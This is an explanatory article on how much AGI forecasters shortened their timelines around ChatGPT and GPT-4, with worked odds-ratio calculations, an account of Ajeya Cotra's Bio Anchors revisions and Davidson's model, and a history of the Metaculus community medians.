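# Did forecasters revise their AGI timelines by the right amount after ChatGPT and GPT-4?

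## How to measure the size of a timeline revision

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that matches people across most cognitive work. An AGI timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. Between 2022 and 2024, most published timelines moved earlier, some by a few years and some by more than twenty. This happened as the public gained access to large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text that can converse, write code and answer exam questions. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and the stronger model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Whether forecasters' revisions were too large, too small or the right size is still disputed.

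A revision can only reflect events that happened before the second forecast and that the first didn't already take into account. If a forecaster published in 2019 and again in late 2023, GPT-3 also came out in between, so only part of the change can be attributed to ChatGPT and GPT-4. A forecaster who published in mid-2022 and again a year later gives a cleaner comparison. Even then, a shift to ten years earlier may be large or modest, depending on the original forecast, the event it concerned and which number the forecaster reported.

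### The distribution and the median

A timeline is a probability distribution over years, with some chance of arrival by 2030, some between 2030 and 2035, and the rest later or never. The year that people quote is usually the median, by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The median doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord splits the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI soon, by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later.

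Different points on a distribution can also move by different amounts. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and again in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the year by which the survey's main target had a 10% chance of being reached moved two years earlier, while the median moved thirteen years earlier.

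Comparing two different summary statistics can show a revision where there was none. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a correction titled *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Several newspapers had compared the group's old modal year (the single most likely year) with a new median. The forecast distributions have a long tail of late dates, which puts the median later than the mode, so the newspapers reported a longer delay than the forecasters had made.

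The wording of the question matters at least as much. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years; they gave the other half fixed intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probabilities. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. For the same event in the same season, the median wait was 17 years among respondents who supplied years and 34 among those who supplied probabilities. The researchers do not know which wording is more accurate and weight the two equally. Equal weighting is tolerable for tracking change as long as the mix of wordings stays the same from one survey to the next.

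### What the forecasts are about

AGI has no agreed test, and each forecast uses its own. Ord points out that even one person's definition tends to be so vague that they might struggle afterwards to name the year AI met it. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers above it know they passed through it but couldn't say exactly where they entered. He still thinks the term is useful for planning, though more so when AGI is far off than when it is close.

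Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky set out the term in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and meant it to be more inclusive than AGI. According to *Transformative AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, TAI is defined by a system's effect on the world, whereas AGI is defined by what the system can do. A system with large gaps in its abilities might transform the economy, and a fully general one might exist for years before the economy changed much.

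Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, wrote that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is also far from obvious what changes an advance in AI would have to bring about to count as comparable to the industrial revolution.

The AI Impacts survey defines two targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as jury service.

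Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the first survey of the series, the median for HLMI was 45 years away and the median for FAOL was 122. The gap exceeded sixty years in the 2022 and 2023 surveys too. Grace and colleagues cannot explain it. Respondents may have taken the question about occupations to include adoption, or having to consider specific jobs first may have made them more cautious. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science.

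Forecasts for two nearly synonymous terms can differ by sixty years in one survey, so the gap between one group's median for TAI and another group's median for AGI is weak evidence of which group is more optimistic. Here, a revision means a change between two forecasts of the same target by the same person, group, crowd or survey.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25; a 40% chance is odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence, takes a simple form in these terms:

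odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster raises their probability of AGI by some fixed date from 20% to 40%. Their odds rise from 0.25 to 0.67, an odds ratio of about 2.7. If new evidence was the only reason for the change, the forecaster has given that evidence a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, meaning they treated it as about 2.7 times as probable if AGI arrives by that date as if it does not.

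Percentage points would be a poor substitute for odds ratios. Moves from 50% to 59% and from 90% to 99% both cover nine points, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.4 and the second by 11. The second move cuts the forecaster's doubt from one chance in ten to one in a hundred, which only strong evidence could justify.

### Three measures that disagree

The simplest measure of a revision is the number of years by which the median moved. Another is the share of the remaining time that the revision removed. Someone who goes from "20 years away" to "10 years away" has removed half. A third is the odds ratio at a fixed date, which is the odds of AGI arriving by, say, 2043 after the revision divided by the odds before it.

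Suppose three invented forecasters revise their timelines on a single day at the start of 2023. Each thinks that, if AGI has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in the next year is always the same. A forecaster whose median is *m* years away then gives AGI a probability of 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*) of arriving within *t* years.

| Forecaster | Median, before and after | Years moved | Share of remaining time removed | Chance by 2043, before and after | Odds ratio at 2043 |
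|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2083, 2063 | 20 | 33% | 21%, 29% | 1.6 |
| B | 2043, 2033 | 10 | 50% | 50%, 75% | 3.0 |
| C | 2028, 2026 | 2 | 40% | 94%, 99% | 6.7 |

Forecaster A's revision is the largest when measured in years, B's when measured as a share of the remaining time, and C's when measured in odds. Measuring in years exaggerates revisions by people who started with distant dates. Their probability is spread over many years, so a small change of opinion can move the median by decades. A's twenty-year revision corresponds to a change of less than ten percentage points in the probability of AGI by 2043. For someone who already expects AGI within five years, even strong evidence can shorten the timeline by at most five years.

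Of the three measures, only the odds ratio can be compared directly with the strength of the evidence, because Bayes' rule puts both on the same scale. But the odds ratio depends on the date chosen. At 2028, the ratios for B and C are both about 2.2, and the large gap between them disappears. Calculating an odds ratio also requires a probability for the same date in both forecasts, and forecasters often publish only a median. Medians are enough to calculate the change in years and shares, but the odds ratio then requires assuming a shape for the distribution.

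### The effect of passing time

Either the predicted date or the remaining wait must change between forecasts made in different years, even if nobody has learned anything. A forecaster who always answers "30 years away" names 2050 in 2020 and 2053 in 2023. Keeping the date at 2050 would shorten the wait from 30 years to 27. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the AI Impacts surveys moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, but the wait fell from 45 years to 38.

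A forecaster also needs some evidence for an earlier arrival to keep the same median date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance of AGI arriving within the coming year, and the year ends without it. With no other evidence, that 4% moves to later years, and the new median sits where the old distribution had reached 52%. If the old distribution put about 2% on each year around that point, the median moves a year later.

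The same effect lowers the probability of arrival by a fixed date. Forecaster B in the table initially gave a 50% chance of AGI within 20 years, by 2043. If B had learned nothing over the next two years except that AGI had not arrived, the chance of arrival by 2043 would have fallen to 46% and the odds from 1 to 0.87. An odds ratio of 0.87 therefore counts as no revision over those two years. If B still gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2043 after the two years, B's odds would be about 15% above that baseline.

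### What a coherent forecaster cannot expect

Probability theory limits how forecasters may expect their own beliefs to change. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gave the rule the name by which this literature knows it: the average of the beliefs one might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely one is to end up with each, must equal the belief one holds now. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

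P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

A forecaster in 2022 might give AGI by 2040 a 20% chance and think it 75% likely that the next language model will impress. If an impressive model would raise the forecast to 22%, a disappointing one has to lower it to 14%, because the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the current forecast: 0.75 × 22 + 0.25 × 14 = 20. Under this rule, the forecaster can't plan to raise the forecast if the model impresses and leave it unchanged if it doesn't. The forecaster can also think it at most 50% likely that the forecast will be 40% on some later date, because any higher probability would bring the average above 20%. Critics who think the revisions came too late and were too small rely on this rule.

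A forecaster can rationally think a forecast is more likely to rise than to fall, as long as the possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the current one. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) gives the example of the 2022 French presidential election, with Emmanuel Macron a 60% favourite. Because he is the favourite, good news for him is more likely than bad, and might raise the forecast to 63%. Bad news would be more surprising and might lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the average stays at 60%, even though the forecast rises two times out of three. A forecaster can therefore make a long run of small upward revisions without making a mistake.

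Sound forecasters have even more room to revise timelines repeatedly in the same direction. The rule applies to the probability of a fixed claim, such as "AGI by 2040", and to the mean of a quantity, but not to a median year. Arrival dates also have a hard lower limit and a long upper tail. Lewis argues that with such skewed distributions, most new evidence moves the mean towards the most likely outcome, while an occasional surprise moves it far out along the tail. AGI forecasts that come down several times in a row may therefore reflect either slow updating or sound forecasting, and the direction of the changes cannot show which.

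### What "proportionate" means

A revision is proportionate if its odds ratio (the new odds divided by the old) matches the likelihood ratio of the evidence, after allowing for the passage of time. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, the likelihood ratio is the probability of systems that good by early 2023 if AGI was coming soon, divided by the probability of such systems if AGI was far off. If those probabilities are 60% and 30%, the ratio is 2, and a forecaster who gave AGI a 20% chance of coming soon should raise that to 33%. Raising it to 40% would require the first probability to be 80%. If both probabilities are 90%, because anyone who followed the field expected such systems either way, the forecaster should not revise the forecast, however impressive the systems are.

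Two people who expected different things of the same release can therefore revise their forecasts differently and both be right. A proportionate revision can also leave a forecast inaccurate. A forecaster who started at an unreasonable 1% and applied a likelihood ratio of 2 would end at about 2%, which is still much too low. A forecaster who realized that the old figure had been a mistake might rightly revise it by much more than the new evidence alone would justify.

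Economists have a formal test for whether people change their beliefs by the right amount. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) proves that if someone follows Bayes' rule, their beliefs move, on average, as much as their uncertainty falls. People who change their beliefs a lot without becoming more certain are over-reacting. Because the equality holds only on average, a single revision cannot fail the test, and AGI timelines provide at most one arrival to average over.

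*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people over-reacted to weak evidence and under-reacted to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If that pattern holds for AGI forecasts, forecasters probably revised their timelines too much if ChatGPT and GPT-4 were weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, and too little if the models were strong evidence.

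## Revisions in reports that forecast AGI from computing power

Some forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI and then work out when anyone could afford it. The best known of these forecasts is *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), usually called Bio Anchors, short for biological anchors. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020 and released the report in September 2020. Two years later she published a revised forecast and listed her reasons for changing it. Few other forecasters have both given probabilities for fixed dates and explained why they changed them, so her case shows unusually well what goes into a revision.

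Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), which she compared to the industrial revolution. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined TAI more precisely as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of twenty-five.

### How the biological anchors method works

The method compares a cost with a budget. In any given year,

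cost of training = computation required ÷ computation per dollar

The cost falls as algorithms and hardware improve. The budget is the most anyone would spend on a single training run, and it rises over time. TAI becomes affordable in the first year the budget covers the cost.

Cotra measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP. Nobody knows how many a transformative model would need, so she drew plausible figures, which she called anchors, from biology. Her main anchors start with an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs and assume a model of comparable size. She then estimated the amount of training data from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size, its data and its performance. Based on the evidence available in 2020, she assumed that the data required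 grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training).

The computation also depends on the effective horizon, which is how long a model must act before it produces one data point worth learning from. For a language model predicting the next word, the horizon is about one second of the model's subjective time. If a model must wait an hour to learn whether a plan worked, each data point takes thousands of times as much computation. Cotra treated short, medium and long horizons as separate anchors, and the short horizon alone ranged from one second to a thousand seconds.

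The lifetime anchor uses the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up, and the evolution anchor uses the computation performed by all animal brains over evolutionary history. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* explains that the genome anchor takes the number of parameters from the size of the human genome and combines it with a long horizon. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution over the FLOP required with 2020 algorithms. She slightly adjusted the combined distribution because the lifetime anchor put substantial probability on amounts of computation that developers had already used without producing TAI.

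The choice of anchors matters less than their variety suggests. In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander reports that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast dates.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for the same result. Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of how much computation it took to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet, a leading system of 2012. By 2019 the most efficient classifier needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a halving only about every two and a half years. She argued that researchers can tune their methods directly to a fixed benchmark but not to a transformative model that nobody has trained, and that such a model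 might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her forecasting model and that many readers would want to change her assumptions.

She estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double roughly every two and a half years. She also projected a simple trend in the cost of the largest training runs.

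In an invented example, TAI would require 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At 2020 prices, that would cost 10^16 dollars, about a hundred times the yearly output of the world economy. Over the next 25 years, better algorithms halve the requirement ten times, to about 10^30 FLOP. Hardware improves by the same factor, so a dollar buys about 10^20 FLOP, and the cost in 2045 is about $10 billion. If a company is willing to spend that much on one training run in 2045, this requirement would be met that year. Repeating the calculation across the distribution of requirements gives a probability for each year.

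At these rates, the cost falls by a factor of four every two and a half years, so a tenfold error in the estimate of the computation required or its price moves the forecast date by about four years, or by less if the budget is also growing.

The calculation gives the date when someone could afford to train TAI. Building it would take further time, and Cotra did not model events that might halt AI research, such as strict regulation. She also gave an 80% chance to the premise that scaling up 2020 methods by a large but not astronomical amount would work.

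### The forecast of 2020

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an earlier summary by Alexander, gives the output of Cotra's model as a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's rounded figures were about 15% by 2036 and a median near 2050. These were close to her overall opinion at the time, so they can be compared with her 2022 figures, which are also overall opinions and do not come from rerunning the model.

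Some readers put their own numbers into the model and got very different dates. One changed each parameter to the value they thought correct and got a median of about 2030. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* used values from a 2022 forecasting tournament, the XPT, and got a median of about 2090. Most of the difference from Cotra's result came from the tournament's forecasts of how quickly computation would get cheaper and how quickly spending would grow after 2025. Even the most aggressive inputs from the tournament's superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) gave lower probabilities than Cotra's.

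A method that can produce 2030, 2050 or 2090 does not constrain its user much. One critic said that if it could yield either 2030 or 2050, people should admit that they start with an intuition and look for parameters to match it. The reader who had got 2030 disagreed, saying that working through the model had changed their intuition. Another critic suspected that social pressure had largely determined the median in advance, and that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander thought this unlikely because she had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress. The critic replied that Cotra had more freedom than Alexander supposed, because she later found several ways to shorten the forecast without changing that parameter. Neither can show what she would have done with different inputs.

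Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that Cotra should have entered core variables, such as the rate at which computation gets cheaper, as ranges rather than single values. In his view, using single values made her distribution too narrow and gave early dates too little probability. A later move towards early dates may therefore partly correct that overconfidence.

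### The revision of August 2022

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), published on 2 August 2022, gave new probabilities of about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Cotra attributed the revision to fairly gradual changes in her thinking over two years. Her whole distribution moved earlier, and the later parts moved furthest.

| Chance of TAI | Date in the 2020 forecast | Date in the 2022 forecast | Years earlier |
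|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 | 6 |
| 15% | about 2036 | about 2030 | 6 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 | 10 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 | 14 |

Cotra calculated the odds ratio for 2036 herself. The chance of TAI by that year rose from 15% to 35%, so the odds rose from 0.18 to 0.54, a factor of about 3. For 2050, the chance rose from 50% to 60%, so the odds rose by a factor of only 1.5. The 2020 forecast put very little probability on TAI arriving by 2022, so two uneventful years would hardly have changed its figures, and neither ratio needs much correction for the passage of time.

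The ratio for 2036 is twice the one for 2050 because Cotra added 20 percentage points to the years before 2036 and took ten of them from the years between 2036 and 2050. The other ten came from dates after 2050. She now thought TAI was much more likely to arrive soon, but she still gave a 40% chance that it would arrive after 2050.

A headline that gives only the median date leaves out the chance of an earlier arrival. Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the new forecast under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader asked for the title to also mention the 15% chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2030, so that nobody would conclude there was nothing to worry about until 2040.

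Other readers questioned the shape of the new distribution. It gave TAI a 10% chance by 2026, only another 5% over the next four years and then 20% over the following six. Cotra agreed that the figure for 2026 looked a bit too high. Readers also noticed that the probability added each year fell from almost 4% before 2040 to 1% afterwards. She defended some decline, because spending on training was growing quickly from a low base and could not keep growing at that rate for decades. One reader accepted this but thought uncertainty about when spending growth would slow should make the decline more gradual. Cotra called the figures volatile, so an odds ratio calculated from them is only a rough measure.

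ChatGPT came out almost four months after Cotra moved her median by ten years, and GPT-4 came out more than seven months after, so neither can have contributed to the change.

### Why Cotra revised her forecast

Cotra gave three kinds of reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner: changes in her reasoning, a corrected input and new evidence about AI. She listed the individual reasons roughly in order of importance.

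She lists the changes in her reasoning first. In 2020 she had assumed that a transformative model would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought automating most machine learning research would be enough. In her simplified example, people would need ten years to get from a certain point to an AI that can do science. If AI systems available at that point make the field ten times faster, the same work takes one year. Automating a single field should require a smaller model than automating all of them, and therefore less computation.

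She had kept the same definition of TAI but changed her view of which abilities would be enough to meet it. Both forecasts therefore predict the same thing, but part of the revision has nothing to do with how quickly AI was improving.

One reader doubted that automating research would speed it up so much. He argued that computation limits even many small experiments, and especially research at the largest scale. The big gains on MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks on which AI had recently done surprisingly well, came when developers applied a lot of computation to fairly simple and mostly familiar techniques. If that is typical, replacing human researchers with AI would leave the main constraint in place. This objection challenges the top item on Cotra's list, so the case for her revision depends a good deal on how she would answer it.

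The lower bar also led her to expect shorter training tasks. In 2020 she had thought that a transformative model might need to learn difficult new skills as efficiently as people do. That training could require examples that each lasted as long as a person takes to learn a skill, which had pushed her median horizon up to several hours. She had since seen little evidence that such training needed less compute than she had thought. But she now believed that the first transformative models could do without efficient learning, because models trained on short programming tasks might speed up AI research first.

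She also gave significant weight to the possibility, which she had neglected in 2020, that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of the brain would be enough. Her old short-horizon anchor had an average horizon of about 32 seconds, while a plain language model has a horizon of about one second. Using the shorter horizon cuts the required computation by a factor of 32. At the rates in the worked example above, that brings the date forward by about six years for this anchor, but by less in a forecast that combines it with other anchors.

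In 2020, Cotra had projected algorithms, hardware and spending as separate trends that would continue whatever happened in AI. She also came to think that profitable AI products would attract more investment in research, and that AI might do some of the research itself. Either would make the trends steeper. Carl Shulman had raised the point with her, and Tom Davidson had done research to develop it.

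Cotra corrected one input, the price of computation. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, the product of three separate errors by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. She left the rate of improvement unchanged. In the worked example, a tenfold correction moves the forecast by about four years at most, but her median moved by ten. The error was also about prices in 2020, so correcting it is not evidence about whether AI progress had sped up since then.

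Cotra's other two reasons came from new evidence. First, AI had kept improving as developers scaled it up. She had already given scaling an 80% chance of working, so this raised her confidence only modestly. Second, progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters predicted. She had not followed those benchmarks closely and was unsure how much weight to give them, but she thought she might need to adjust more than she did.

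Some of the evidence favored longer timelines. She had expected companies to have built more products with language models by 2022, such as assistants that write emails or do simple shopping, and programming tools that users liked better than the ones available. A 2022 result known as Chinchilla also indicated that training data should grow in proportion to N, the number of parameters, whereas she had assumed it should grow in proportion to N^0.8. This change increased the data, and therefore the computation, that her forecast required to train a model of a given size.

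Her interpretation of Chinchilla puzzled some readers, because the result showed developers how to get better performance from the same computation, which would normally be a reason to expect TAI sooner. Whether it is depends on what the forecaster assumes TAI requires. Chinchilla raises the computation needed to train a model the size of a brain, but lowers the computation needed to reach a given level of performance.

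Another reader worried that there might not be enough training data. According to this reader, Cotra's median transformative model required about 22 trillion data points, while one estimate put all publicly available text at about 3.2 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that language models train on). Video, audio and private text could supply some of the rest, and developers can also use less data if they use more computation.

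Cotra thought the reasons for expecting TAI sooner were much stronger than those for expecting it later. She noted that she had incentives to update her forecast sluggishly, and that most of her social group expected TAI soon.

The reasons Cotra ranked as most important were conclusions she could in principle have reached in 2020. She wrote that the factor of 3 for 2036 reflected both what she had observed and what she had worked out by thinking more. Only the effect of the observations can be compared with the likelihood ratio of new evidence. If the observations contributed a factor of 1.5, for example, further thought contributed a factor of 2, because the two multiply. Cotra did not publish a split, so the total doesn't show whether she gave the events of 2020 to 2022 the right weight, though the order of her list suggests that they contributed much less than a factor of 3.

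### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a model usually called the compute-centric framework. It keeps Cotra's central comparison between the effective compute available (training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) and the amount that AGI requires, but adds the effect of AI on AI research. In Cotra's 2020 model, algorithms improve at the same rate no matter how much of the research AI systems can do. Davidson's model counts the work that AI systems can do as part of the total research effort, so algorithms and hardware improve faster as AI does more of it. These improvements lead to more capable systems, which can take over more of the research.

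This feedback has little effect while AI can do only a small share of the work. As that share grows, developers close the last part of the gap to AGI faster, but the amount of computation that AGI would require with 2020 algorithms stays the same.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043. (Cotra's rounded median for the original model was about 2050.) The ten-year shift came from a change in the model's structure. Davidson did not need GPT-4 to see that AI might speed up AI research, and mathematicians and economists had discussed the idea long before either forecaster used it.

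Davidson's publication date is also misleading because at least some of the reasoning behind his median of 2043 is older than ChatGPT, even though he published it afterward. Cotra had already credited his research in August 2022. *Ajeya Cotra*, a collection of passages about her from Alexander's blog, includes his report that she moved to 2040 partly because she found Davidson's work convincing. The 2043 median is therefore not simply a second forecaster's reaction to ChatGPT, and its agreement with Cotra's 2040 is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts would be. Subtracting another ten years from Cotra's 2040 to allow for AI speeding up research would count the same argument twice.

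Davidson's model also shared a weakness with Cotra's, since growth in effective compute later outpaced the inputs of both.

### Cotra's later forecast

After GPT-4, Cotra gave a shorter timeline in an online exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had published his own estimates. She said hers were now similar, perhaps a year later at the 25% point and a year or two later at the median, which works out to a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032.

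The milestone they were discussing was much easier to reach than TAI. A commentator who compared the forecasts thought the difference would add about two years to his own median. If the same two years apply to Cotra, her median for TAI had moved from 2040 to about 2033 or 2034.

Her 2022 figures allow an estimate of the odds ratio for this second revision. She had given TAI a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036, so a straight line between them gives 25% by 2033 and 28% by 2034. Raising either to 50% multiplies the odds by between 2.5 and 3. Without the two-year allowance, the factor would be about 4. With the allowance, the revision covering ChatGPT, GPT-4 and everything else up to the exchange is about as large in odds as the one she made before ChatGPT, and a little smaller in years.

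This comparison is rough because it relies on someone else's estimate of the gap between two milestones and on a brief reply instead of a full set of probabilities. It also cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT and GPT-4 from that of later systems.

The total change since 2020 is much larger. Cotra's original model gave TAI a 5.2% chance of being affordable by 2028, 9.1% by 2031 and 10.6% by 2032. Her later odds are about 6 times as high for 2028 and 8 to 10 times as high for her new median date. The easier milestone in her later forecast inflates both ratios. Using the 2020 figures for affordability lowers them, because the chance that someone would have built TAI by each date was lower still.

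## Revisions by forecasting groups, crowds and surveys

Groups of forecasters seldom explain why they changed their minds, as Cotra did, but they cover many more people, and some forecast often enough to show in which months their views changed. The best documented crowd uses Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit a forecast as a probability distribution. Metaculus combines the submissions into a community forecast that changes from day to day.

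### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus users forecast when two versions of AGI will first appear. The weaker version is a single system that can pass a short list of tests most graduates would find easy. The stricter version must also show expert knowledge, have robotic skills such as assembling a machine from written instructions, and pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the machine from a person.

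Neither median fell steadily. A commenter on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) pointed out that the weaker question's median had been as early as 2032 in August 2020 and as late as 2047 in October 2021. The stricter question's median also moved later during 2021. Commenters who studied a plot of its history put the turning point near December 2021, but one of them could not think of anything that month important enough to explain it. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to identify a particular month.

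Around March 2022, the Metaculus median was October 2042 for the weaker question and mid-2057 for the stricter one, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Leong recorded 2036 for the weaker question on 12 April. By 20 April it was 2032, and a reply to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) gave 2045 for the stricter one. The medians had fallen by ten and twelve years in about a month. Roser (2023), in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, also dates a shortening of about a decade to that spring and attributes it to breakthroughs that came faster than many people had expected.

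Scott Alexander discussed the drop while it was happening, in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). The drop coincided with the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM and the Chinchilla result on training data. Alexander found it odd that these would halve the expected time remaining, because he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade. He suggested an information cascade as an alternative explanation, in which people adopt a view because others around them hold it. Many of the site's AI forecasters read LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had announced at the start of the month that he expected AI to arrive fairly soon and probably kill everyone. Alexander did not know whether that kind of alarm could change a forecast.

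The median on the weaker question fell by another three years between April and June. In May, DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could both play games and handle text. One forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026 on that news because he had doubted that anyone would bother to combine such different skills in one system. His revision was a reasonable response to the wording of the question, but it is weak evidence about when AI will match people across most work.

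In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), 81 people predicted which AGI date the site's best forecasters would favor in July 2022. Their median guess was May 2035, with half of their probability between May 2031 and October 2040. The answer was June 2030. The question probably refers to the weaker version of AGI, whose community median that week was March 2029. Five months before ChatGPT, the top forecasters had already moved to an earlier date than the crowd had thought likely.

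The table below traces both medians to the end of 2024. The figures for summer and December 2022 come from a blogger's log, *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022). Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed published timelines, supplies the value for 11 October, and Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives those for 31 October. The June 2024 medians are from *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*

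| Date of forecast | Weaker question, median | Stricter question, median |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| About March 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2045 |
| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 | – |
| 11 October 2022 | – | 2039 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
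| June 2024 | 2027 | 2031 |
| December 2024 | – | 2031 |

Snapshots taken close together can differ by a year or more. On 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) put the weaker median a little over two years away and the stricter one about ten. The weaker median was half a year earlier than the figure in The Decoder, and the stricter one was about a year later. From then until the end of 2024 the medians hardly moved. The stricter one stayed at 2031, and the weaker one shifted later by about a year.

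### How much of the fall came before ChatGPT

By 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, the median for the stricter question had fallen by 17 years since March, to 2040. It fell by about nine more years by the following spring, so roughly two-thirds of the fall, measured in years, came before ChatGPT. For the weaker question, the proportion is about 85%.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 account for a larger share of the revision on the other two measures. The stricter median was 35 years away in March 2022, about 17.5 years away at the end of October, and 8.5 years away in spring 2023, so the remaining time roughly halved both before and after ChatGPT's release.

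The spring 2023 median was October 2031, which means a 50% chance of AGI by that date. The October 2022 forecast gave a 29% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2039, and a straight line between the two puts the chance by October 2031 at about 33%. Only a median is available for March 2022, but if AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, as in the earlier worked example, the chance by October 2031 was 17%. That assumption fits this crowd well. On 20 April 2022 it would have put the stricter question's quartiles (the dates with a 25% and a 75% chance) at 2032 and 2068, and the actual quartiles were 2032 and 2067.

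The chance by that date therefore rose from 17% to 33% before ChatGPT and from 33% to 50% after it. The odds rose by a factor of 2.4 and then 2.0. The same calculation for the weaker question, at January 2026, gives factors of about 3.5 before ChatGPT and about 2 after. Allowing for the months in which AGI did not arrive would raise all four factors slightly.

Measuring from March 2022 makes the early fall look larger, because both medians had moved later during 2021. The weaker one had already reached 2032 in 2020, so its fall to 2032 in April 2022 only returned it to its earlier level. Between August 2020 and ChatGPT's release, the weaker median fell by about four years, and it fell by another two or three by spring 2023.

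ChatGPT itself had little immediate effect. *The end of the world is getting nearer* checked the weaker question nine days after the release to see whether ChatGPT had moved the forecast, and found that it had not moved much. The median was then October 2027, at most 14 months earlier than it had been at the end of October. Most of the later fall came between that check and the weeks after GPT-4. By then people had used ChatGPT for months, so the forecasts don't show how much of the fall came from that experience and how much from GPT-4.

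The Metaculus community medians are better evidence of what an interested crowd believed than of when AGI will arrive. In a comment under Leong's 2023 post, a reader compiled the site's Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each probability and what happened, so lower is better. On 13 AI questions, the community forecast scored 0.254 a year before the answer was known, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. A separate forecast that Metaculus itself calculates scored 0.107. Thirteen questions are few, and none of them concerned events decades away.

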